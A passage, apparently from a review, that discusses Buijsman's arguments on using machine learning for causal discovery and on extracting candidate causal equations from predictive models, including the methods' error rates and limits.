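However, the researchers had drawn the causal graph in advance, so the models estimated the size of effects that people had already assumed might exist. Lemos and colleagues similarly built Newton's laws of motion into their network. Buijsman replies that all causal inference requires such assumptions, and that machine learning can also help with the graph. His evidence that it can help with the graph is mixed. One method he describes trains many networks, each based on a different graph, and selects the graph whose network best reproduces the data.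 In a test with known causes, the method found one true arrow in 54 of 100 runs, reversed it in 35, and included one false arrow in 95. Buijsman acknowledges that intervening in the world is the only sure way to identify causes.

He also sees a use for scientists' existing predictive models. Researchers have begun to extract short sets of equations from large networks and check them by intervening on both the equations and the network. One team did this with Alpaca, a language model with seven billion parameters, as it judged whether a price fell within a given range. A description with at most two intermediate steps matched the model's behaviour in 85 per cent of cases. Equations extracted in this way from a model of the climate or a disease would describe physical or medical quantities, and a scientist could read them as a hypothesis about causes.

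The hypothesis might well be wrong. The method would extract the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death from the pneumonia model. It would extract equations that violate the conservation of energy from some climate models, as the models themselves do. Including more variables, such as how intensively each patient was treated, may help, but a predictive model still has no way to represent how its inputs affect one another. Buijsman expects scientists to refine the equations through experiments that change one thing at a time, and thinks the model would deserve part of the credit for any explanation that passed these tests.
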